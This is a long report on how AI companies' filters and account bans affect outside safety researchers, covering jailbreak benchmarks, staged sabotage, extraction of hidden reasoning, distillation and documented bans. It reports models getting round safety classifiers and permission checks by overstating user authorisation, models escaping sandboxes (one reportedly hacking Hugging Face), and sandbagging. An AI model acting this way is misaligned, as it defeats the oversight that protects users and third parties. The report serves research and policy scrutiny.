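| OpenAI, flagged content in general | Staff "may review" it |
| OpenAI, stopping an organisation's access over biology or chemistry | No mention of review in the procedure |
| OpenAI, revoking one identified user's access over hacking | After human review and warnings |
| OpenAI, revoking a whole organisation's access over hacking | OpenAI may limit access while it reviews the activity |
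| Anthropic, enforcement in general | A combination of automated systems and human review, in no stated order |
| Anthropic, its published biology cases | Anthropic investigated before it banned the accounts |

The only explicit commitment to human review before a penalty covers individual users whom OpenAI can identify and who seem to be hacking. Their loss of access is temporary. For an organisation that hasn't identified its users, OpenAI describes limiting access during the review, so a laboratory could lose access before anyone has looked at its work.

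The EU documents don't establish whether a person approves each ban. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI says that human oversight supplements its automated systems and that it has safeguards against mistaken or disproportionate outcomes. It also says it counted warnings as suspensions in the accompanying data, so the suspension figures include people who never lost access. Anthropic's overview for the EU describes classifiers and action against accounts but doesn't mention human review of bans.

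Anthropic tells banned users on its appeals help page that its Safeguards team "can further investigate why your account was disabled", which places a human check after the ban. The wording is consistent with software having closed the account but doesn't prove that it did.

The number of bans makes routine human review unlikely. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take around 1,300 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week, though many of the accounts are probably fakes that don't need that much attention. Specialists seem to investigate far fewer accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which its automated safeguards and threat investigators had found.

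A higher threshold would make human review more practical. In the invented example, spending ten minutes on each account would take about 650 hours a month for the 3,880 accounts over the lower threshold and 45 hours for the 270 over the higher one. A reviewer who read a researcher's whole history, not just the flagged messages, might notice that the prompts came from a published test set, or that the user was recording refusals and never tried to use a dangerous answer.

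Even a careful reviewer can only apply the company's rules, which mostly forbid uninvited safety tests. A reviewer could correctly recognise that a researcher was honestly testing safety and still uphold the ban.

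## Which features of a safety experiment look like abuse?

An experiment looks like abuse when it repeats forbidden requests, asks for dangerous knowledge or tells a model to deceive someone. Researchers usually can't remove these features without changing what the experiment measures. Companies have published a fair amount about how they handle such requests, which they mostly refuse or pass to a weaker model. They have published much less about which experiments lead to a warning or a ban.

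### Thousands of harmful prompts

Researchers measuring how often jailbreaks work on a new model might take 500 requests that it should refuse, rewrite each in ten ways and send every version three times, because the model's answers can vary. That makes 15,000 requests. They could also use an automated attacker, a program that writes a jailbreak, reads the reply and revises the jailbreak until it works or the attempts run out.

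Both studies break OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety tests and Anthropic's ban on unauthorised jailbreaks. The benchmark looks like abuse to a misuse classifier because it is a long series of requests for forbidden things. The automated attacker looks worse because it rewords a request as soon as the model refuses, as a determined criminal would. A human reviewer might notice that the benchmark moves from drugs to forgery to malware within minutes, whereas a criminal usually wants help with one problem, but this variety doesn't reduce the number of flags.

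AI companies commission the same kinds of attacks on their own models. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has extra filters, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few vetted partners, has some filters lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both versions, describes attacks on the filters by its own staff, bug bounty hunters and the UK's AI Security Institute, and concludes that breaking the hacking safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An outside researcher who wanted to check that conclusion would have to carry out the same attacks without the company's invitation.

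The documented response to a single harmful prompt is a refusal. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes between a classifier blocking a request and the model declining it. For classifier blocks, the API usually gives a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". This helps researchers, who in 2024 often could not tell a filter from the model's own judgment. However, the category can be blank. According to spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), third-party notes on the documentation, a block also arrives as a normal, successful response, not an error. A script that checks only for errors could count blocked requests as answers and report a jailbreak rate that is far too high.

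### Questions about viruses and poisons

An exam of 300 questions about growing and handling viruses covers a subject restricted by the weapons rules, even though the researcher builds nothing, and each question may trigger a biology classifier.

Anthropic runs its own test of this kind, using virology questions that include images. It used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. Outsiders get Fable 5 with its filters on. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It reports that an August update cut fallbacks, in which a weaker model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's own testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5, so an outsider's virology exam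 would mostly measure Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.

Researchers can at least see when this happens. The chat apps show which model answered, and the API blocks the request and gives a reason unless the customer has turned on automatic fallback. Anthropic bills customers for biology requests that it blocks before any output, but not for hacking requests, so a researcher can pay for biology test questions that the model never answered.

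Anthropic defends the broad filter by arguing that the same biological knowledge can help or harm people. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, began by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. This is a strong argument for blocking answers, but it also means that a legitimate purpose does little to protect the person asking.

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. The requests included questions about spreading pathogens through the air, vaccine-resistant measles and the poison ricin, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides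 that OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, which the law did not require.

The Journal's findings do not show whether any of these users were testing the system. Some may have been curious, some malicious and some researchers, and a researcher would have asked about the same subjects. A tester would also have wanted the result the newspaper reported, proof that the model gives dangerous answers. The case is therefore good evidence that people can lose their accounts for asking such questions, but it does not show how OpenAI treats researchers.

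The case also shows that a model's answer doesn't mean the company approves of the question. The Decoder reports that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because they feared blocking health researchers. If a model refuses less, the company has to rely more on action against accounts afterwards. A tester who gets answers freely may think the questions are acceptable and keep going.

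### Tests of hacking ability

To measure a model's hacking ability, researchers might give it 50 programs with known flaws and ask it to write a proof of concept (a small piece of code that shows the flaw is real) for each. The hacking rules allow this on the researchers' own practice network, but the classifier receives requests for working attack code, and the code doesn't show who owns the network.

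Fable 5's filters send requests that look like hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Companies also block some requests they consider harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and says a request has to look "very clearly safe" to pass, which a request for an exploit rarely does.

People who saw the same test disagreed about whether it was an attack. Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon found a jailbreak that let the model write proofs of concept, and the Trump administration moved to restrict access to both versions of the model. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions.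 If specialists can disagree about whether the same prompts are an attack, an automated classifier will not reliably distinguish attacks from defensive work.

Anthropic later brought Fable 5 back. In a note quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, the company described a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch and said it would block many more benign requests as a result. Some of these restrictions have since eased. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, says that all users may search source code for vulnerabilities. The new models' filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

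### Experiments on deception

Misalignment experiments often contain no dangerous information at all. Their problem is that the researcher has to create or invite the bad behaviour.

Some experiments use a company's tuning service, which trains a private copy of the company's model on examples a customer uploads. A researcher might upload 3,000 samples of code with hidden flaws, then ask the trained copy about unrelated subjects to see whether the dishonesty spreads. OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety tests covers this experiment. Because the uploaded file contains only bad examples, it resembles one meant to remove a model's safeguards. A company could reject the file, withhold the trained copy or act against the account. It is much less clear how companies usually respond to these uploads than to chat requests.

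In another method, the researcher gives an agent an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, such as weakening a password check, to test how well a second model detects the sabotage. Anthropic's own staff run such tests too. The Fable 5.1 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models they have tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

An outsider who repeated these tests would leave a record of a user telling an AI system to plant a weakness and hide it, and that instruction may break Anthropic's jailbreak rule. The model may also refuse the task, and Anthropic tests whether its models refuse to help with AI safety research. There is little public evidence that staged sabotage alone has led to bans.

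Deception researchers also ask for a model's hidden reasoning. After an agent wrongly reports that every check passed, a researcher might ask it to write out, step by step, how it arrived at that report. OpenAI's rule against extracting hidden reasoning may cover this. Anthropic's usage policy has no such rule, but the company has a refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that try to extract the model's summarised thinking. So a researcher can trigger a classifier with a request that the usage policy doesn't mention.

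### Why sampling a model looks like copying it

Anthropic watches for requests for Claude's hidden reasoning partly because rivals have used them to copy the model. Its February 2026 report accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation describes behaviour that overlaps heavily with ordinary measurement of models.

Anthropic names three signs of a distillation attack: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training a model. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which anyone might send once. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

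A careful experiment also has to be large and repetitive. If a model deceives its user once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher who runs the scenario 100 times has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of seeing at least one deception. Running it 3,000 times raises the chance to 95%. The scenario has to stay almost the same each time, or the researcher won't know what caused a change in the model's behavior. The researcher therefore sends thousands of nearly identical prompts about one skill.

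The grading looks suspicious too. Researchers rarely read 15,000 answers themselves, so they ask a model to score each one against written criteria. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers the same way, to train its own model with the scores. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Deception researchers ask for something similar after a model gives a false report. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well.

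| Campaign | Exchanges | What it collected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, alternatives to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools |

The number of exchanges per account does not distinguish distillation campaigns from safety research. The 16.5 million exchanges came from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 700 each, which is far fewer than a single researcher's benchmark might need. Anthropic identified the campaigns from other evidence, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and details that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. A researcher with one account under their own name would have none of these links, so Anthropic could probably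 tell them apart if it investigated. However, its automatic filters act before any investigation, and on Fable 5 they include one for distillation.

Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on educational accounts and security research programmes. It says fraudsters exploited these routes, along with startup schemes, most often. Honest researchers use them too. The company says it is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for copying the model without making them worse for legitimate customers. Outsiders can't yet judge whether this will work, and such changes could affect studies that depend on the exact wording of the answers.

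### The limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it limited how much the model would help people build large AI models. The system card disclosed the limit, but users saw no notice when it applied. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Requests about biology and hacking, by contrast, produced a visible notice.

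The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original description of how the limits worked. Anthropic could alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations while it ran, or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is reassuring for most customers, but a laboratory that trains models every day could be one of those few organisations.

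Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, and it argued that a filter would also stop those who ignore the terms. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces its explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it to find its limits. It said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, release it sooner and make very few mistakes.

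Goldman quotes objections from Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models and called Anthropic "anti-science", and from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI. Howard argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hampering everyone else, so the technology would still advance and power would become more unequal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports concern that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would prevent academic research. The Next Web (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis said the model was degrading the firm's work on running AI models efficiently.

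Howard objects to the limit itself, and that objection would apply even if Anthropic announced every restricted answer. The secrecy caused a separate problem for safety researchers, who need to know what they are measuring. Some of them study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If they had tested Fable 5 on a task that triggered the hidden limits, they would have found real underperformance and could easily have mistaken the effect of Anthropic's limits for sandbagging.

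Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days, apologised and revised the system card. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that, with this change, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The Next Web points out that the restriction itself remained.

The revised system card says the classifiers narrowly target work such as pretraining pipelines (the systems that feed text to a model in the first and largest stage of training), training across many machines, and AI chip design, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. According to Silicon Canals, Anthropic gave a somewhat different scope in a press statement the evening before the revision, covering data pipelines at the largest scale and software for certain non-standard chips, and said the aim was to stop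 foreign adversaries. Neither description makes clear whether the classifiers cover a common kind of safety study, in which researchers filter dangerous material out of the training text and train a small model to see what it learns. These researchers are building a pretraining pipeline, but not a frontier model.

### Agents that work unattended

Coding agents make all these resemblances stronger. A researcher can ask an agent in the evening to write 500 deception scenarios, run each 30 times and grade the results. By morning the agent has sent 15,000 test requests and another 15,000 to grade the results, and nobody has read any of them. A person running the study by hand would probably notice the first few blocked requests and stop to find out why.

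An agent may instead try to get around a block. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, a job of 30,000 requests would produce fewer than three cases on average, though an experiment with many blocked requests might produce more. Anthropic holds users responsible for their agents' actions, so a researcher could break the rule against bypassing safeguards without choosing to.

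Agents can also leave the test environment. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off space meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In a far more serious incident in July 2026, The Decoder reports, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an outside researcher's hacking test went wrong in the same way, it would become a real attack from the researcher's account.

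If OpenAI emails a warning to an administrator who doesn't know about the experiment, an unattended job can keep running through the seven days that the company usually allows after a warning. The penalty then falls on the organisation, so one student's job can stop the work of ten colleagues.

The table lists each kind of experiment with the relevant rules and the responses that companies have described or reporters have documented.

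| Experiment | Rule it touches | What the company can see | Response on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of harmful prompts, or an automated attacker | OpenAI: uninvited safety tests. Anthropic: unauthorised jailbreaks. Google: circumventing safety filters | Many forbidden requests, often reworded after a refusal | Refusals; stricter filters for repeat violations |
| Virology or toxicology questions | Weapons rules; OpenAI's ban on uninvited safety tests | Dangerous subjects, asked about in detail | Blocks or fallback to a weaker model; OpenAI suspended accounts whose owners' purposes are unknown |
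| Hacking tests on a practice network | OpenAI: uninvited safety tests. Anthropic allows authorised security testing | Requests for working attack code | Fallback at Anthropic; temporary loss of access at OpenAI |
| Training a model on bad behaviour | OpenAI: uninvited safety tests. Anthropic: possibly the jailbreak rule | A file made up of harmful examples | Unclear |
| Staged sabotage | OpenAI: uninvited safety tests. Anthropic: possibly the jailbreak rule | Orders to deceive or to hide damage | Unclear |
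| Requests for hidden reasoning | OpenAI: extraction by circumvention. Anthropic: no specific rule in the usage policy | Requests to reproduce the model's thinking | Refusal through the API at Anthropic |
| Large-scale sampling and grading | Limits on training models with the answers | High volume and repetitive prompts | Fallback on Fable 5; bans for networks of fraudulent accounts |
| Research on training large models | Anthropic's ban on building competing models | Code for training systems or AI chips | Hidden weakening at first; visible fallback or refusal since June 2026 |
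| Any of these, run by an unattended agent | The same rules, plus responsibility for the agent's actions | More requests, quick retries, possible activity outside the test | The same responses, which can extend to the whole organisation |

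## Which researchers have been warned or suspended, and how well is each case documented?

Several researchers have said publicly that an AI company warned them or closed their account, but few of them study AI safety, and the companies have rarely explained their reasons. The best-documented case involving AI safety testers is from September 2024, when OpenAI emailed warnings to people who had tried to expose a new model's hidden reasoning. The evidence for account closures is mostly the account holders' own statements.

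Evidence that a company warned or suspended someone is usually better than evidence of why. The account owner can publish the company's notice, but often doesn't know the reason, because the notice may contain only a general label and people tend to blame whatever they were doing at the time.

### Four companies and one named artist

The broadest claim is also the least detailed. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and described Midjourney as the most prolific. They withheld details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many people lost accounts, what they were testing or whether they got their accounts back. Because twenty-three people signed the paper, many of them established academics, it is reasonable to believe that each company suspended someone, but not to conclude anything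 more precise.

The only person they named was Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI who later worked with him, reports that Southen noticed the latest version of Midjourney's image generator could produce a picture very close to a famous still from *Joker*. Southen repeated the result with other films and posted examples on X. Midjourney revoked his access and deleted his history the same day.

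The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money* adds that, according to Southen, the company deleted images because of his comments and removed him from its group on Discord, the chat service people used to access the generator. The Decoder's reporter used the same kind of prompt to make pictures resembling Gandalf from *The Lord of the Rings*. That supports Southen's finding about the product but doesn't explain the ban.

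Southen kept testing, and *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which he wrote with Marcus, reports experiments on Midjourney and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. Longpre and colleagues say that Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or justification. They add that such suspensions, without refunds, soon cost hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it difficult to open new accounts. Southen is one of Longpre's 22 co-authors, so their paper doesn't independently confirm his story.

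Marcus called the first ban retaliation and a sign of "consciousness of guilt". The speed of the ban makes a link to Southen's public posts plausible, but Midjourney could have acted just as quickly because his pictures appeared to infringe copyright. The repeated suspensions are weaker evidence of hostility than they seem, because a company may close a banned user's next account simply because it belongs to them.

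Tim Boucher, an artist in Canada, accidentally found a way to make Midjourney produce nude images while asking it for pictures of a "dystopian resort", according to the Daily Dot. An article about the flaw appeared on 1 February, and he says Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours later. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned from Platform* reports that he asked for a refund, his past images and the reason for the ban. Midjourney had not replied to him or The Debrief when that report was published.

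The timing again suggests that publicity triggered the ban, though an article describing forbidden images would also have alerted the company to a possible breach of its rules. Southen and Boucher both found flaws in a product, which makes their work close to red teaming. Neither was studying whether an AI system deceives people or helps them build weapons, so their cases are weak evidence of how a company treats that research.

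### OpenAI's warnings about hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that showed users only a summary of its reasoning, written by a second model. Some people tried to get o1-preview to reveal its original reasoning, and OpenAI began emailing them warnings.

Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* quotes OpenAI's warning to users of o1, code-named Strawberry. OpenAI told them it had flagged their requests for "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning", its internal name for o1. OpenAI was therefore threatening to withdraw one model, which is milder than closing the account. Landymore describes no one who lost access.

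80 Level's *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models* identifies some of the people involved. Marco Figueroa of Mozilla wrote on Twitter that he had been so absorbed in red teaming that he missed OpenAI's warning email, which came "after all my jailbreaks". He protested that he was "researching for good". Another user, Thebes, said she received "the scary letter" after using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Lukas Bogacz and Riley Goodside, who worked at the training-data company Scale AI, supported her claim.

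There is good evidence that OpenAI sent the warnings. Several people came forward under their own names or long-standing handles, and the press covered the emails while they were still arriving. Business Insider published *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* on 20 September 2024.

The evidence about what triggered the warnings is weaker. Landymore notes that some users blamed the phrase "reasoning trace" and others the word "reasoning" alone. The second explanation is probably incomplete, because people use that word in many ordinary questions. Figueroa's case may be different, because he had been running jailbreaks, which OpenAI could have described as circumventing safeguards even if he had never asked about the model's reasoning. The warnings may have had several causes, although press coverage treated them as a response to one forbidden question.

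OpenAI said it hid the reasoning because it wanted the model to think without a filter, so that its own staff could look for problems in the raw text. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning also protected a competitive advantage. Landymore points out that this leaves more of the responsibility for the model's safety with OpenAI and makes red-teamers' work harder. People who got the email had to choose between stopping an experiment and risking their access to the model they were studying.

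### AI researchers in 2026

The most detailed account from 2026 is an anonymous post on OpenAI's community forum, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, which was online by August. The writer describes themselves as an AI professional and PhD candidate who researches the security of language models and ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They say academic prompts, run in a sandbox, triggered a "Cyber Abuse" flag and OpenAI closed the whole account. They lost more than two years of conversations, API access and their prepaid credits.

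Some hours later, according to the post, a member of OpenAI's Trust & Safety team reviewed the research logs and cleared the candidate, who quotes the email: "We have determined that we incorrectly issued a warning on your account." The account stayed closed anyway. The candidate blames a race condition, a software fault in which two processes run in the wrong order, for letting an automated final decision override the human one.

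That explanation is possible, but the quoted sentence supports a simpler one. OpenAI treats a warning and a deactivation as separate measures, and in the email it withdrew only the warning. It may have closed the account for another reason, or the sender may not have noticed that the account was closed. Someone signing as "Smith" replied on the forum, promised to investigate and moved the discussion to a private support ticket, but neither confirmed nor disputed the candidate's version.

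If the quoted email is genuine, OpenAI wrongly warned someone who studies language models. The post is much weaker evidence that safety research caused the ban, because the candidate's description of the research is vague and "Cyber Abuse" fits an experiment on hacking better than one on sycophancy. The candidate does include ticket numbers, but only OpenAI could check them.

Another 2026 case involves an evaluation harness, a program that runs tests on a model and records the scores. 0dev's *Discussion Sparked Over Alleged Anthropic Account Ban for Using Evaluation Harness*, a summary of social media posts, reports that a Twitter user accused Anthropic of banning an account for using a harness with a different company's model. 0dev's *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses* reports that an Anthropic representative denied that the company had such a policy and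 blamed a false positive by an automated account classifier.

0dev gives only a brief second-hand summary of this case. It doesn't identify the account's owner or explain what they were testing, so they could have been a safety researcher or a programmer choosing between two products. With better documentation, the case would be valuable because the company itself reportedly gave the cause. It would also suggest that software can lead to a ban on an innocent account, which Anthropic's published rules leave unclear.

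Some researchers are also losing access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A forum post titled *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes an email announcing that OpenAI is closing the service. Existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

After that date, outsiders can no longer use the service for experiments such as training a model on flawed code. But OpenAI is withdrawing it from everyone, so researchers who lose access have not been suspended.

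### Security researchers

Security researchers usually use AI models to study other software, such as the programs inside a phone or a television, rather than to test the model itself. Their cases matter to AI safety researchers because AI companies may apply the same classifiers to both groups.

The best-known recent case involves a security researcher with the account name log4j. CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes the case in full. OpenAI disabled the researcher's account on 23 October 2026. In its email, OpenAI said only that the account had violated the terms and usage policies in connection with "Cyber Abuse", and included an appeal button.

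About two days earlier, log4j had published a series of posts about gaining full control of their own 2025 Samsung television after it showed them suspiciously well-targeted ads. The television's built-in software was encrypted, so log4j opened the set and connected directly to its circuit board. They said the set had an always-on voice service and sent data to Samsung and about 400 partners. Nobody had independently verified those findings, and Samsung had not commented.

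The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI banned log4j for investigating their own television. The post in which log4j announced the ban did not mention the television, and only the dates connect the two. The researcher said they had never used OpenAI to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and had only reverse-engineered software on their own machine, meaning they took apart a finished program to learn how it works. They said this had "triggered Daybreak". Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted security defenders, so log4j probably meant the filters that reserve some abilities for its members.

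OpenAI had still not confirmed which activity it flagged as of 28 October, according to another Vietnamese report, Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. The evidence that OpenAI closed the account is fairly good, but the only evidence of the reason is log4j's belief.

CafeF also reports that log4j had spent about two weeks before the ban buying computers to run AI models at home, partly because Daybreak was triggering too often. This suggests that OpenAI's filters had been catching the researcher's requests for some time, which would fit a system that adds up flags. The ban doesn't fit the milder procedure OpenAI describes to developers, in which suspicious hacking activity can lead to a temporary loss of access. log4j put the loss at about $500, plus some accumulated resets of their usage limits, and criticised OpenAI for relying on a very primitive classifier.

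An earlier account, chasepd's blog post *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, online by March 2026, describes waking up to find that Anthropic had closed the writer's personal account. The writer works in security and had used Claude for about a year to review code, write security documents and sometimes help with bug bounties or practice machines on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Anthropic also blocked their phone number. It refunded their subscription but not the money they had paid for API use.

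Anthropic's only explanation was an automated message about "violations of our terms of service". Those terms cover much more than hacking, including the countries where people may use Claude, so the message doesn't show that security work caused the ban. chasepd believes it did but is puzzled by the timing, since they had been doing the same things all along. Anthropic could have changed a classifier or begun enforcing a rule more strictly, or the ban could have been unrelated to the work.

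A few weeks after chasepd appealed, Anthropic introduced an appeal form for security professionals. chasepd reasonably took this as a sign that others had the same problem. The form supports the general complaint that abuse detection catches security workers, but it doesn't show why Anthropic banned chasepd.

### Bans with other explanations

The label OpenAI gave log4j and the PhD candidate also appears in cases where nobody was doing research. In a forum post titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter says OpenAI closed their account after they pasted in CVs from applicants for offensive security jobs, which involve testing systems by attacking them. They believe the wording of the CVs set off a classifier. CafeF mentions several other users who reported the same label and denied doing any security work.

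If these stories are true, a "Cyber Abuse" notice is poor evidence that its recipient was doing research of any kind. The classifier may react to vocabulary, or to something about the account that its owner doesn't know. The stories could also be false, since a criminal would have reason to pose as a recruiter.

Some accounts are suspended because of software faults, not because of anything the user did. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, a local news item from June 2026 based on a post by OpenAI, reports that the company acknowledged wrongly suspending people for this reason. A computer science student who lost their account on 5 June blamed the fault in a forum post, *Account Suspension Appeal*, and said that other users had already received an email admitting the mistake and regained their accounts.

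The student used ChatGPT to study and to keep notes on deep learning experiments. If they had been testing jailbreaks that week, they would probably have blamed the jailbreaks, and the case would have looked like convincing evidence of a company punishing a safety researcher. Anyone who collects these cases has to allow for such coincidences, particularly when Anthropic alone bans millions of accounts in six months.

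The causes are clearest in cases that companies publish themselves. The main example is Anthropic's five biology cases of September 2026, though the scientists it banned were studying viruses and toxins, not AI. Neither the cases companies publish nor those users publish are typical of all bans, because companies have an interest in publishing bans they can defend and users tend to publish bans they resent.

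### The cases compared

The table groups cases by the kind of person involved and lists the better-supported ones first within each group. It grades the evidence that the company acted separately from the evidence of why it acted.

| Who | Company and date | Notice | Outcome | Evidence of the action | Evidence of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers and people testing AI products** | | | | | |
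| Marco Figueroa, Thebes and others | OpenAI, September 2024 | "attempting to circumvent safeguards" | Warning | Good: several people and matching emails | Fair: the emails name a rule, but the triggers are disputed |
| Reid Southen | Midjourney, by March 2024 | No reason given | Repeated suspensions | Fair: his own account, with details from a later co-author | Weak: timing |
| Tim Boucher | Midjourney, early February | No reason given | Account deleted | Fair: his own account in two outlets | Weak: timing |
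| PhD candidate | OpenAI, by August 2026 | "Cyber Abuse", then an admission of a wrong warning | Still locked out when the post appeared | Fair: anonymous, but a reply on the forum took up the case | Weak: the candidate's belief |
| Unnamed researchers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, by March 2024 | Withheld | Suspensions, details withheld | Fair: named academics vouch for them | None published |
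| User of an evaluation harness | Anthropic, by August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: second-hand summary | Weak: same summary, which reports a company statement |
| **Security researchers** | | | | | |
| log4j | OpenAI, 23 October 2026 | "Cyber Abuse" | Account disabled | Fair: own posts, covered by the press | Weak: log4j's belief |
| chasepd | Anthropic, by March 2026 | "violations of our terms of service" | Account closed, subscription refunded | Fair: own blog post | Weak: chasepd's belief |
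| **Other users** | | | | | |
| Biologists | Anthropic, published September 2026 | Not published | Accounts banned | Good: Anthropic's own report | Good: Anthropic cited evasion of its regional limits |
| Student | OpenAI, June 2026 | Unknown | Still waiting when the post appeared | Fair: own post, and OpenAI admitted a fault that month | Weak: the student's belief |
| Recruiter | OpenAI, 2026 or earlier | "Cyber Abuse" | Account closed, appeal refused | Weak: anonymous post | Weak: the recruiter's belief |

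The table includes no case in which a company has confirmed closing a named AI researcher's account because of a safety experiment. Other cases may have been reported only in small forums or private messages, or too recently for anyone to have checked them.

### Rarity or silence

The small number of documented cases could mean that companies seldom ban safety researchers. Many academics have published jailbreaks openly, including several people who signed the 2024 paper. Companies also benefit from this work, since it exposes flaws they can fix. Researchers who expect trouble can use downloaded models instead.

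AI researchers also complain publicly when a company obstructs their work. The first o1 warnings drew protests from named people within days, as did the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that no clear line separates building frontier models from much technical safety research, and that Anthropic's safeguards had often blocked harmless requests in the past. Its concern was weakened answers rather than bans. If a company had closed the accounts of a whole group of alignment researchers, someone would probably have written about that too.

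An individual researcher has more reason to keep quiet. Complaining about losing an account over a jailbreak test means admitting to a test that the rules forbid. The researcher may also be waiting for an appeal or hoping to work for the company. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases they would not describe, so at least some of the silence is deliberate. A researcher who receives a one-line notice may not know that the experiment was the cause, and could then report only a lost account.

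The number of public cases isn't enough to work out a researcher's risk of losing an account, because we don't know how many of those banned speak up. Suppose 3,000 outsiders test models for safety in a year and three describe a ban. If everyone who lost an account spoke up, the risk was one in 1,000. If only one in 100 did, 300 people lost their accounts and the risk was one in ten.

Companies could narrow that range, but they handle individual cases in private. Smith's reply to the PhD candidate on OpenAI's forum also closed the public thread, and any later decision went to a support ticket that only the candidate and OpenAI could read.

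## What happens on appeal, and how often is a ban reversed?

Anyone who loses an account at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can appeal. The same company decides the appeal, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a decision by a set date. Anthropic reports that it overturned about one ban for every ten appeals in the first half of 2026, up from one for every thirty in the previous six months. Its figures don't separate researchers from other users, so they don't show how often banned safety testers get their accounts back.

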